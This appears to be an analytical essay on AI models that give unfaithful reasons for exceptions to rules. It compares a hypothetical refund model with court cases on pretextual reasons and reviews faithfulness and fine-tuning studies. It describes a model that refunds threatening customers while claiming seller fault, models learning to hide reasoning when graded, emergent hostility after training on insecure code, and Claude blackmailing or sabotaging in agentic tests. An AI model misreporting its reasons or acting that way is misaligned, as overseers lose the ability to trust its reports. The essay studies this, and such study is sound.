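The Commission had at least been open about its reasoning. In 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask every household about citizenship. The only reason his memorandum gave was that the Department of Justice had asked for the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Schwartz and Hayes (2019), in *The Supreme Court Temporarily Blocks Citizenship Question on the 2020 Census*, report that Ross had started work on the question about a week after taking office, when there was "no hint" that he was thinking about voting rights, and that his own department had gone to great lengths to get the Justice Department to make the request.

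In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Chief Justice John Roberts and four colleagues held that the Constitution and the census statute allowed a citizenship question, and that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had made a reasonable choice on the evidence before him. But Roberts and the other four justices held that the decision was unlawful because the reason Ross gave was not his actual reason. They sent the matter back so that he could explain himself honestly, without calling the decision "substantively invalid." The justices wrote that agencies have to give reasons so that courts and the public can examine them, and that "accepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of the enterprise," a passage quoted in NWPB's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question Blocked For Now From 2020 Census*.

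Of these officials, Ross is the closest to the shirt model. His memorandum gave a reason that could have justified the decision, and someone who read only that document would have found nothing wrong with it. The company reran the model's decision without the threat, but the justices could not rerun Ross's without the Justice Department's request, so they relied on dates and correspondence. Even that was unusual, because courts normally accept an agency's stated reason and look behind it only after a strong showing of bad faith.

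Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by two others, objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action as a pretext. In his view, a decision does not become invalid because an official had "other, unstated reasons" for it, and no evidence showed that voting rights had played no part. Thomas seems to require only that the stated reason contributed something to the decision, while the majority thought it had to explain the decision adequately. The shirt model fails the majority's test and might fail Thomas's too, since the audit could not show that the seller's fault made any difference when a customer threatened a bad review.

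English courts have dealt with officials who correct a false reason after making a decision. In the Court of Appeal's *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995), a man who had come from Greece asked the council for housing. The council wrote in January 1994 that he had made himself homeless intentionally because he could reasonably have stayed in his accommodation in Greece, and that it did not believe his family had suffered harassment there. He challenged the decision, and by June the council admitted that its stated reason was inaccurate. Its principal homelessness officer then swore a statement that gave fundamentally different reasons for the same decision.

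The Housing Act 1985 required the council to give its reasons when it told an applicant of such a decision. The trial judge took the officer's new reasons into account and ruled for the council. The Court of Appeal reversed him, holding that the council could not justify its decision with reasons wholly different from those in the letter, and that Ermakov was entitled to have the decision quashed. Quashing cancelled the refusal and required the council to decide again, but it did not give him a home.

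The trial judge, Louis Blom-Cooper, had held in *Regina v London Borough of Islington, ex parte Hinds*, another homelessness case, that having to give reasons disciplines decision-makers, and that the public has more confidence in decisions when it knows that officials can support them. A reason that an official composes after someone has sued can't have disciplined the original decision. It also comes too late for the applicant, who has already spent his effort answering the wrong reason.

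### When both reasons may have operated

Fred Doyle was an untenured teacher in Ohio. According to FIRE's *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle*, he had fought with another teacher, argued with cafeteria staff, sworn at students and made obscene gestures to girls. He then told a radio station about his principal's memorandum on how teachers should dress. The school board did not renew his contract. Past Paper Hero's *Mt. Healthy City Sch. Dist. Bd. of Educ. v. Doyle* reports that the board mentioned both the gestures and the radio call.

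In Mt. Healthy v. Doyle (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court decided what a court should do when an employer may have acted on both a lawful and an unlawful reason. A school board had declined to rehire a teacher, citing obscene gestures he made to students and his call to a radio station. The gestures were a lawful reason, but the First Amendment protected the call. Under the Court's test, the teacher first has to show that his protected speech was a motivating factor. The board can then show that, more likely than not, it would have made the same decision without it. The lower court had not given the board that opportunity, so the justices sent the case back.

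The Court wanted to protect Doyle's rights without "undesirable consequences" that those rights did not require. If the call alone were enough to win, a bad teacher who expected to lose his job could save it by calling a radio station. The same-decision test puts Doyle in the position he would have been in had he not made the call.

This is a legal version of the counterfactual test, except that a court has to imagine the second run, while the company can carry it out. Once the teacher has shown that the bad reason played a part, the board has to prove that it made no difference, so the board loses if the evidence is unclear. That is sensible because the board knows more about its own decisions. The company would not meet that burden, because the audit suggests that the model would probably have refused this return without the threat.

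But the test matters to Doyle for a reason that does not apply to the refund. A school board may decline to renew an untenured teacher's contract for almost any reason, but not to punish him for speaking. If the board would have renewed Doyle's contract had he not made the call, it wronged him. The company would not have refunded the shirt without the threat, but it owed the customer that refund.

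### What separates the cases

Three differences between the cases explain most of the results, and a reviewer can use them for exceptions that no court will ever see.

It matters whether the reviewing court can decide the merits itself. The justices could calculate Gowran's tax, and a judge can decide whether a driver turned without signaling. But the justices could not decide whether managers should profit from a reorganization or whether a census should ask about citizenship, because Congress had left those choices to other officials and more than one answer was lawful. In such cases a court often has no single correct result to affirm, and the official's reasoning determines which lawful answer becomes the decision.

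It also matters whether the decider was given its power on condition that it act for reasons it can state. *Chenery* rests partly on this, since a court can't check whether an agency has stayed within its powers unless it knows what the agency was doing. The council in Ermakov's case had a statutory duty to give reasons. By contrast, *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* points out that courts regularly uphold laws on grounds Congress never stated. The article argues that distrust of the lawyers who defend agencies doesn't fully explain why courts treat agencies more strictly.

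The cases also differ in whether a bad motive is part of the wrong. Doyle's whole complaint was that the motive was bad. A traffic stop could pass the Fourth Amendment test, where motive is irrelevant, and still fail the Equal Protection test, where motive is central.

These differences give different answers for three of the refunds discussed so far:

| | Shirt arrived torn | Seam arrived loose and split in use | Courtesy refund to a customer with no claim |
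|---|---|---|---|
| Can reviewers decide the merits alone? | Yes, the company owes the refund | Only that a refund is defensible | No, either answer is acceptable |
| Does the power depend on giving reasons? | If the company requires them | If the company requires them | If the company requires them |
| Is motive part of the wrong? | No | Not usually | Yes, if the model chose by name |
| Nearest case | *Gowran* | *Department of Commerce* | *Mt. Healthy* |

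The torn-shirt refund is therefore a case where a false reason does not undermine the decision. Most exceptions that companies would leave to a model are probably more like the loose seam, because companies ask for judgment when their rules don't determine the answer. A model that misstates its reason in such a case resembles Ross, and the company may be unable to tell why one customer got a refund and another did not.

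### Is sending a decision back an empty formality?

Reversing an agency's decision may seem pointless if the agency can reach the same result again with better reasons. Justice Hugo Black said so in his 1943 dissent in *Chenery*. The Court could make the Commission "use more words," he wrote, but he could not imagine how more words would make its purpose any clearer. He seems to have been right, since the Court upheld the same result in 1947, in an opinion by Justice Frank Murphy, who had joined Black's dissent.

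Justice Robert Jackson thought that judicial review was "a hopeless formality" for people challenging the Commission if it could win by giving new reasons for an unchanged result. He noted that the Court had deferred to the Commission's accumulated experience with a problem that, according to the same opinion, the Commission had never faced before. He also objected that the Commission would not commit itself to a general rule, so nobody could tell when it would next treat managers this way.

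The Court accepted a version of Black's objection in *NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon* (1969). The National Labor Relations Board, which supervises union elections, had ordered an employer to hand over a list of its employees' names and addresses. The Board relied on a rule it had announced in an earlier case without following the procedure for making rules. Justice Abe Fortas and three colleagues thought the Board had made the rule improperly, but they upheld the order because nobody doubted what the Board would do if they sent the case back.

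The objection is strong when the outcome is certain and the decider has been open about what it wants. It is weaker in the census case. The government had said that it had to finalize the form by the end of June, and five days after the ruling the Justice Department announced that the form would not include the question. The deadline alone may explain this. But the Secretary could have given his actual reason in a few pages, and the question never returned, so having to give an honest reason may have changed the result. Even in *Chenery*, the second round finally gave the managers an argument about conflicts of interest that they could attack and other companies could read.

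### Where the comparison with a model fails

In *Chenery* and the census case, the court sends the decision back because it has no authority to make the decision itself. A company reviewing its own model has that authority. It gave the model the power to make exceptions and can withdraw that power at any time, so in this respect it is more like Congress than a court. If its reviewers find that the shirt arrived torn, they can approve the refund themselves and record the correct reason. They can do the same with the loose seam, where a court would have to defer.

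Sending a decision back also works only if the decider can reconsider and is then held to the reasons it gives. The Commission spent two years on its new reasons and defended them in public. A language model can produce a new justification for any result in seconds, so Jackson's worry about agencies applies to it much more strongly. A second justification from the shirt model would show nothing new, since its first was already sound.

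The outcome would also be uncertain, unlike in *Wyman-Gordon*. If the company removed the threat and asked the model to decide again, the model would probably refuse the refund. Doubt about the result is a reason to send a case back to an agency, but in the case of the torn shirt it is a reason not to ask the model again, because the customer might lose money that the company owes her.

The people who went to court in these cases had also lost money, shares, housing or a job because of the decision they challenged. When a court set a decision aside, it helped the person the false reason had harmed. The customer with the torn shirt gained from the model's decision, so setting it aside would help nobody.

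The closer parallel to *Ermakov* is a polite customer whose shirt also arrived torn and whom the model refused. Suppose it told her that she had not proved when the tear happened. She sends the delivery photo, and the model refuses again. The company then reviews the case and says the real problem was that she had missed a deadline for complaints. Under the rule in *Ermakov*, the company could not defend the original refusal on the new ground. It would have to make a fresh decision and let her respond about the deadline, as the Supreme Court let Gowran respond to the government's new theory. No law requires a shirt company to follow a housing authority's procedure, but she has the same complaint as Ermakov, that she spent her effort answering a reason that was not the real obstacle to her refund.

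## Estimating what to expect of the next exception

The polite customer whose return the model refused needs a correct decision about her own shirt. The company also has to decide whether the model should handle the next customer's return, so it needs to predict how well the model will do. A manager estimating how many of next month's exceptions will be right can use any evidence that improves her estimate, and the moral worth of the original refund doesn't matter for this purpose. People disagree about whether she needs to know the model's operative reason or whether a record of correct decisions is enough.

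### Is a good record enough?

The case for relying on the track record is strongest in medicine. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, answers commentators who object to leaving medical decisions to systems that can't give reasons for them. He points out that doctors already make many decisions they can't fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. He thinks that where people don't understand the causes well, explaining how a result came about can matter less than producing it and checking its accuracy.

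Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend a similar view of computer simulations. They start from process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. On their version, computational reliabilism, scientists may trust the results of a reliable simulation even if it involves more calculation than anyone can follow, as simulations often do. *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the approach to algorithms in general.

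On this view, the company could ignore the sentence about the seller's fault and count how often its reviewers agreed with the model's exceptions. If they nearly always did, it could let the model keep making them.

Other researchers think that correct decisions alone are weak evidence. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in Nature in 2026 by researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguishes performance from competence. UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the university where the co-author and philosopher Joshua May teaches, explains that a model performs well morally if its outputs are appropriate, and is competent if it produces those outputs because of morally relevant considerations. May and his co-authors wrote that evidence of competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale."

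They call one obstacle to getting such evidence the facsimile problem. A model can imitate moral reasoning well, and we can't tell from the output alone whether it is an imitation. This is partly because models have trained on the usual test questions and on what people have written about the answers. The researchers recommend asking unfamiliar questions and varying both details that should matter and details that shouldn't. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine if it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference.

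Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that a justification has value only insofar as it expresses considerations that the agent would treat as equally binding in similar situations. If a clerk accepts a return because the seller was at fault and would do so for anyone, his colleagues can predict how he will treat the next customer with a torn shirt. The shirt model's justification doesn't support such a prediction, because the model refused most polite customers whose shirts arrived torn.

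Snoswell and colleagues also surveyed 69 papers published from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. Of these, 33 asked the models to justify their verdicts, but none investigated whether the models reached their verdicts for the reasons they gave.

The two views are closer than they look. Durán and Formanek list past success as only one of four sources of reliability, along with verification and validation, expert knowledge, and robustness analysis, which examines whether a result survives changes to the inputs or assumptions. The company's audit is a kind of robustness analysis, so a reliabilist has no reason to ignore it. She can deny that the model has to provide explanations and still want to know what its decisions depend on.

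### Twenty right exceptions and one bad test result

The company can partly calculate how much knowing the operative reason adds to the evidence of a good record. Suppose the reviewers have judged 20 of the model's exceptions from the facts and found all of them right. The company thinks the model may be either a fault-tracker, which accepts a return when the seller was at fault and is therefore always right, or a threat-tracker, which accepts a return when the customer threatens a bad review. All the numbers below are assumptions, and a real company would have to replace them with its own estimates.

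Suppose threats and the seller's fault went together in 95% of past requests, so tracking threats gave the right answer 95% of the time, but they will go together in only 40% of new requests. The company initially considers the two accounts equally likely.

A fault-tracker was certain to get all 20 exceptions right, while a threat-tracker had a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The probability that the model is a fault-tracker is therefore 1/(1 + 0.36), or about 74%. The company should expect it to decide about 84% of new requests correctly, since a fault-tracker would get them all right and a threat-tracker 40% of them (0.74 × 1 + 0.26 × 0.4).

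Now the company tests whether the decision depends on the stated reason, and finds that removing the seller's fault makes no difference. Suppose this result has a probability of 0.05 if the model is a fault-tracker, because tests sometimes go wrong, and 0.9 if it is a threat-tracker. The probability that the model is a fault-tracker falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.36 × 0.9), or about 13%. Expected accuracy on new requests falls to about 48%, slightly worse than chance.

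But suppose that new requests resemble old ones, so that threats and fault still go together 95% of the time. Expected accuracy is then about 99% before the test and 96% after it. Learning that the model probably responds to the wrong thing lowers the company's estimate of its accuracy by three points.

The test lowers the probability of a fault-tracker by about 60 percentage points. The loss in expected accuracy is those 60 points multiplied by the share of new requests in which threats and fault do not coincide. The company should expect to lose 36 points if that share is 60%, and 3 points if it is 5%.

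The other assumptions matter too. In each row of this table, one of them changes and the rest stay as they were.

| What changes | Chance that the model is a fault-tracker, before and after the test | Expected accuracy on new requests, before and after the test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74%, then 13% | 84%, then 48% |
| Threats match fault in 95% of new requests | 74%, then 13% | 99%, then 96% |
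| The record has 100 right exceptions | 99%, then 90% | Over 99%, then 94% |
| The company starts at nine to one for a fault-tracker | 96%, then 58% | 98%, then 75% |
| The test is weaker (0.3 for a fault-tracker, 0.6 for a threat-tracker) | 74%, then 58% | 84%, then 75% |

If the record of right exceptions is long enough, the company can reasonably suspect that the test went wrong. The test result is 18 times as likely from a threat-tracker as from a fault-tracker, and each right exception favors a fault-tracker by a factor of only 1/0.95. It would take about 56 more right exceptions to cancel the result, which a busy returns desk could collect in a week.

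However, a record can only help if it includes requests that the two kinds of model would decide differently. Each past exception in the calculation had a one-in-twenty chance of exposing a threat-tracker. If threats and fault had always occurred together, a thousand correct exceptions would have left the company at even odds. But accepting a torn shirt from one polite customer would rule out a pure threat-tracker. The company should therefore look for requests with only a threat or only a fault before it counts the rest. If there are none, it can write some and send them to the model, as the audit does.

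The calculation also assumes that a model that ignores its stated reason must be following a bad one. That holds in the shirt example, but may not when several good reasons support an exception. Suppose a hospital's model lets a relative visit after hours and writes that the ward is quiet. Perhaps it would have let her in on a busy evening too, because the patient is dying.

We can allow for this by adding a third account, in which the model follows a good reason that it does not state, and so is always right. Suppose the hospital thinks all three accounts are equally likely. If the test result is as probable under an unstated good reason as under a bad one (0.9), expected accuracy falls only from 91% to 85%. So learning that the stated reason made no difference is less useful than learning what did make a difference.

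### When the next customers are different

The most important assumption is that new requests will resemble old ones. To judge whether they will, the company has to consider how its customers will change, because studying the model can't settle the question.

The shirt model doesn't track only fault or only threats. The audit measured how it treats each kind of customer, so the company can use those rates directly without choosing between the two accounts. The numbers of customers in this table are invented, and each column adds up to 100. Threats and fault go together for 95 of the past customers and 40 of the new ones.

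| Customer | Model decides correctly | Past customers | New customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt arrived torn, threatens | 90% | 57 | 16 |
| Tore it, threatens | 14% | 3 | 24 |
| Shirt arrived torn, asks politely | 31% | 2 | 36 |
| Tore it, asks politely | 95% | 38 | 24 |

The model would decide about 88 of the past requests correctly, but only about 52 of the new ones. About 92% of the returns it accepted in the past would have been right. At that rate, it would make 20 correct exceptions in a row about one time in five, so the clean record in the calculation above would not be very surprising even from this model.

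Among the new customers, about 54% of accepted returns would be right. The model would also refuse about half of the 52 customers whose shirts arrived torn. These refusals would not appear in a record of its exceptions, because the model applied the rule to them. A company that reviews only accepted returns will miss one of the two mistakes that a threat-tracker makes, so it needs to review a sample of refusals too.

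Customers may change for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a bad batch that sends torn shirts to hundreds of polite people. They can also change because of the model. If word spreads that a threat gets a refund, more people who tore their own shirts will make threats. The rule that threats usually accompany real faults would then fail because the model relied on it. The comparison with aspirin is limited here, because a patient's body doesn't change when she hears what the drug responds to.

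Experiments on moral reasoning show how much a model's results can depend on the kind of case. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) gave six models twelve short moral scenarios from published research. They also collected answers from ordinary people, kept the best one for each scenario, and had 590 other people compare the answers in pairs. The models' answers did at least as well as the human answers on every question the raters were asked, such as which answer best identified the morally important features.

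Kilov and colleagues then wrote twelve new scenarios that included some irrelevant details and no morally loaded language. On these, several models did significantly worse than people at finding the morally important features. One was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had slightly outperformed people on the published scenarios. Its score there was 0.14 on a log-odds scale, which implies that a judge would have preferred its answer to a person's about 53% of the time. Its score on the new scenarios was −0.35, which implies about 41%, according to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of research in this area.

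These models are now old, and newer ones may do better on both sets. The published scenarios may also have been in the models' training data, and the new scenarios differed from them in several ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate why the scores fell. For the returns desk, a familiar problem described in an unfamiliar way can count as a new case. A model's success with tidy complaints about torn shirts doesn't show how it will handle a rambling message that doesn't mention the tear until the fourth paragraph.

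The format of a question can also affect a model's answer. According to the roadmap, as quoted in UAB Reporter, models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether researchers asked for a short written reply or offered multiple choices. If the company replaces its email inbox with an online form, it should treat part of its record as out of date.

### Do stated reasons help predict decisions?

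A company that can't test a model on every kind of request may hope to learn from what the model writes about itself. It can do this without believing that the model has reasons in the way a person does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals because that is the best way to predict it. The company then needs to know whether reading the model's stated reason improves the prediction.

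*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures this directly. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient with a given profile has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer, and the profile of a similar patient. It predicts what the first model will say about that patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

The researchers call their measure normalized simulatability gain. It is the predictor's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it, divided by the most that accuracy could have risen:

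(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 77% with them, the gain is 0.07/0.30, or about 23%. A gain of 100% means the explanations made predictions perfect, zero means they didn't help, and a negative gain means they made predictions less accurate.

The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets covering diagnoses, income, employees likely to quit and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Outside the dilemmas, which they processed separately, the two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Averaged over five predictors, the gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, depending on the model, or 3.8 to 10.8 points in plain accuracy. Explanations from the best models thus corrected about a third of the predictors'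 mistakes.

Some of those remaining mistakes were unavoidable, because a model that answers inconsistently is hard to predict whatever it writes. For one model, Qwen3-32B, the researchers estimated that even a perfect predictor could have reached a gain of only 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% they measured. Inconsistency therefore explains less than half of the shortfall.

The average gain was much smaller on moral dilemmas (6.0%) than on diabetes (42.8%). In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a "principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who had relied on the stated principle would have expected it to continue again. This explanation was among the roughly 7% from leading models that misled every predictor.

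Deciding about a return is less dramatic than deciding about a car crash, but both involve weighing a rule against a reason to break it. So the result for dilemmas might be a better guide to rule exceptions than the average across all seven datasets. However, most returns are routine and depend on a few facts, like a diagnosis.

The gains don't show that models know why they decided as they did. The researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The gain was then 28.0% to 33.2%, compared with 30.2% to 35.9% when models explained themselves, so another model's explanation supplied about nine-tenths of the benefit. The remaining 1.7 to 4.3 points are some evidence of self-knowledge, though for most of these models they may come partly from access to their own chains of thought. The advantage was smallest, but still present,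 in the Gemma models, which don't write chains of thought.

Unsurprisingly, an outsider's explanation helps people predict a model's decisions. If the model usually decides for sensible reasons, someone who knows that it approved a loan and reads a sensible argument for approving it will predict its other decisions fairly well, whoever wrote the argument. But the argument will be a poor guide when the model decided for a different reason, which is when a company most needs a warning.

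We can apply the same measure to the shirt model. Suppose a predictor has seen it accept a torn shirt from a customer who made a threat, and has to predict its decisions on the audit's 200 polite requests about shirts that arrived torn and 200 threatening requests about shirts that customers tore themselves. Without an explanation, the predictor might guess that the model will accept every time. That would be right for 62 of the polite requests and 172 of the threatening ones, or 58.5% overall. After reading that the model accepted the first shirt because the seller was at fault, the predictor would expect it to accept all the polite requests and refuse all the threatening ones. That would be right for 62 and 28 of them, or 22.5% overall.

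The gain is (0.225 − 0.585)/(1 − 0.585), or about −87%. The shirt model's sentence is a good justification, but it is much worse than no justification for predicting these requests.

A company can run this check on its own model by asking a few employees to predict its decisions, half of them with its stated reasons and half without. A good score would still guarantee little about a particular exception, because it is an average. The published results come mostly from short profiles with fixed features and yes-or-no answers, and the predictors were not the strongest models available. The models tested also had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and how the results would carry over to models that do is an open question. The threat of a review may give a model something like that incentive if its training rewarded respectable explanations.

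Older experiments are less encouraging. MINT Lab describes one in which GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 answered two questionnaires, one about abstract moral values and one about concrete situations. The values the models endorsed explained 1% to 10% of the variation in their concrete judgments, compared with 17% to 38% for people. Another study tested more than 50 models on variations of the trolley problem. The models appealed more often to duties in their chains of thought and more to consequences in the explanations they gave afterwards.

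The trolley result is a practical problem for anyone who forecasts from stated reasons. A model that decides by duty and one that decides by consequences will often agree on the first case and disagree when the numbers change. If the chain of thought and the explanation support different forecasts, the company should test both on new requests rather than pick the more persuasive one. Freire and colleagues use "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression of a humanlike mind that fluent language creates without sufficient evidence. A manager who has read a hundred well-written sentences about the seller's fault may expect the model to weigh fault, even if its hundred decisions gave her no reason to.

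### Reasons that change what a model learns

So far the model has stayed the same while its customers changed. Training also changes models, and the same act can then lead to different later behavior depending on the reason that accompanies it.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. On a set of selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. When the researchers repeated the training with the same flawed code but had users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, the resulting model did not become hostile.

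Both sets of examples contained the same code, so the code alone can't explain the difference. One plausible reading is that the first model learned to act like someone who secretly harms users, and the second like someone who helps a teacher. A person who saw only the code could not have predicted which model would turn hostile.

Inoculation prompting uses the same effect deliberately. Developers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behavior, then leave it out when they use the model. Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish," the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training changes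 the model's general habits less. They also found that similar instructions reduced the hostility that follows from training on insecure code.

This evidence suggests that a right act doesn't by itself determine what a model will do next. If a company trained a model on accepted returns of torn shirts, the model might learn to give refunds when the seller is at fault or when a customer makes threats, depending on what else the examples contained. A record of correct refunds wouldn't show which it had learned.

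But the evidence doesn't show that a false account by the model would have the same effect. In the experiments on insecure code, the reason came from the user's request, and in inoculation prompting it comes from an instruction that the developers wrote. None of these experiments varied only the model's own explanation of its decision. Their effects also came from training, and writing a false sentence to a customer doesn't change the shirt model's settings. The sentence could affect a later model only if the company trained that model on its log. The examples would then contain the customer's threat, the refund and a claim that the refund was for the seller's fault, and these experiments don't show whether the new model would learn to give refunds because of threats or because of sellers' faults.

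## Deciding what to do with the act, the record and the model

The company has to decide whether to train a later model on its log and, if so, what the log will contain. It also has to decide what to do about the refund it has already paid and the model that is still answering customers.

### The refund, and the refusals nobody noticed

The company owes the customer with the torn shirt her refund, so it should not reverse the refund or send the case back to the model the way a court might send one back to an agency.

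Reversal makes more sense when the refund was wrong. The man who tore his shirt on a fence had no claim to his $30. If he told the company that the shirt arrived torn, it can fairly ask for the money back. If he admitted what happened and the model paid him anyway, the mistake was the company's, and most companies would rather write off $30 than argue about it. The refund for the loose seam should also stand. Reviewers could defend either granting or refusing it, so it would be unfair to take the money back because of how the model reached its decision.

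The audit gives the company a stronger reason to reopen the model's refusals. With the mix of past customers assumed earlier, about 7 of every 100 requests ended in a wrong refusal, compared with 4 or 5 that ended in a wrong refund. About 6 of those 7 customers had made a threat. The model refused only a tenth of the threatening customers whose shirts arrived torn, but they were by far the largest group. Reviewers could find both polite and rude customers by searching for every refusal in which the customer reported damage on delivery, rather than looking for polite customers first.

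The company can tell the customer that she is keeping her refund because the shirt arrived torn. Although the model misdescribed its own decision when it gave this reason, reviewers who have looked at the photo can accurately give it as the company's reason for upholding the refund.

### What goes in the file

The model's sentence about the seller's fault is still in the company's files. Replacing it with the true reason, "refund granted because the customer threatened a bad review," would set a worse precedent. A new clerk could mistake that for policy, and a model that looks up past cases or trains on them could learn to pay people who make threats.

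The company can avoid this by recording the justification and the explanation separately:

| Entry | Torn-shirt return |
|---|---|
| Decision | Refund granted by the model, upheld by reviewers |
| Why the refund is right | The shirt arrived torn, as a photo from the day of delivery shows |
| What the model wrote | The seller was at fault |
| What the tests found | Accepted 28 of 30 times with the threat, 2 of 30 without it |
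| What later cases may rely on | The company takes back shirts that arrive torn. A threat is not a ground for a refund |

The model's original justification should stay in the file, because an auditor who saw only the reviewers' corrected version could not learn that the model gives reasons it did not act on.

For most exceptions, nobody will have run any tests, and the fourth entry should say so. It also helps to label the model's sentence as what the model wrote. Many companies would file it under "reason for decision", which encourages later readers to assume someone has tested it.

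### Rewarding the exception, the reason, both or neither

Suppose the company now wants to train the model by rewarding outputs it likes. If the company rewards correct decisions and ignores the reasons, the model can keep using the threat as a proxy for the seller's fault. When threats and fault go together in 95 of 100 requests, a model that relies only on threats is rewarded 95 times, and only the other 5 requests push it toward checking the shirt.

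The company can increase that pressure by writing training requests in which a threat is as likely to come from a customer who tore her own shirt as from one whose shirt arrived torn. A model that responded only to threats would then be right only half the time. Rewarding outcomes can therefore remove a proxy, but only one that the company has thought of. If nobody suspects that the model responds to how upset a customer sounds, the company won't write the calm messages about torn shirts that would train it to stop.

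Rewarding good reasons creates a different problem. Raters will give the sentence about the seller's fault full marks for plausibility, whether or not it is faithful. A model that admitted to giving in to the threat would score worse than one that wrote about fault, so training would favor writing about fault. Penalizing a model for the bad reasoning it writes down can also teach it to hide that reasoning. OpenAI says in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it aims not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning, though it has sometimes done so by accident.

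Rewarding both the decision and the written reason is less safe than it looks, because a model can earn the two rewards separately by basing its decision on the threat and writing about the fault. The shirt model already does this whenever a threat and a fault occur together. Rewarding neither leaves the model as it is, which is reasonable if the company has few decisions that reviewers have judged from the facts, since it would otherwise be training on its own guesses.

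The dilemma comes from grading each answer alone, and it is less severe if the company grades answers to several versions of the same request. The company then rewards the decision if it changes when the seller's fault changes but not when the threat changes. It rewards the stated reason only if changing the fact cited in that reason changes the decision. This takes several runs for every training example and works best where the facts are as simple as they are in a return.

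### Learning from people's reasons

A company can show the model how people decided and why, instead of rewarding the model's own reasons. DiSorbo and colleagues did this with the answers they had collected about the torn shirt and nine other situations. In December 2024 they asked 303 adults in the United States whether they would break a rule in each situation, and why. Each person saw one of six versions of each situation.

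People's answers depended heavily on how far the case strayed from the rule. When a pizza chain delivered only within 10 miles, 90.6% refused to deliver to a customer 25 miles away, but 59.6% agreed to deliver to one who lived a hundredth of a mile past the limit. 92.3% would buy flour that cost a cent more than a friend had allowed. The models mostly refused in all three cases.

The researchers then fine-tuned two models by training them further on selected examples. Some versions learned from people's yes-or-no answers alone, and others from the answers followed by the explanations, which together averaged about 18 words. The table gives the average gap between each model's refusal rate and people's, in percentage points.

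| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |

DiSorbo and colleagues conclude that models need to learn how people decide as well as what they decide. The GPT-4o results fit this, and the version trained with explanations needed only 50 examples, compared with 303 for the version trained on answers alone. But OpenAI's system rejected many of the training sets, so the GPT-4o results cover only four situations for answers alone and five for explanations. The Gemini comparison is cleaner because both versions learned from all 303 people in all ten situations, and there the version trained with explanations did slightly worse.

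Training on explanations carried over to unfamiliar rules. Models that had learned from one situation came closer to people's refusal rates in the other nine, with an average gap of 23.6 points for GPT-4o and 15.8 for Gemini. Like people, they also refused the more extreme versions more often, so they hadn't simply become more lenient. DiSorbo and colleagues say that Gemini models trained only on yes-or-no answers also did better in unfamiliar situations, but they give no figures for this, so it is unclear whether the explanations helped the training carry over.

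The company should also be careful about using people's decisions as the target. A model that matched people perfectly would refuse a refund for the torn shirt about 27% of the time, as people did. If the company owes the refund, each of those refusals is a mistake. A record of how people decide is most useful where the right answer is a matter of judgment, as with the loose seam, and less useful where reviewers can determine the answer.

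This training also doesn't make the model's reasons faithful. After fine-tuning, the models' explanations on average resembled people's almost exactly on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, but this shows only that they were plausible. In the training examples, the yes or no also came before the explanation, so the models learned to write a decision and then a sentence that people would write to support it. The people's own explanations may not have been faithful either, if they explained themselves as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did.

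### Explaining why the rule exists

Developers have tried a more ambitious version of the same idea by teaching a model the values behind its rules. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a failure that Anthropic had found in its Claude models. In tests with fictional scenarios, a model acting on its own at a company could reach its goal by blackmailing an employee, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something of this kind in 22% of the tests.

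The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant turning down similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new examples using instructions that encouraged the assistant to be open about its uncertainty, speak up about unjust rules and leave the final decision to people, and they removed the instructions before training. In the new examples, the assistant still turned down every temptation but usually discussed its ethical reasons. Training on these examples reduced the rate to about 3%.

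A smaller set of examples worked equally well, although it looked nothing like the tests. In each example, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice that followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. As one step in preparing the set, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the rate rose to 19%.

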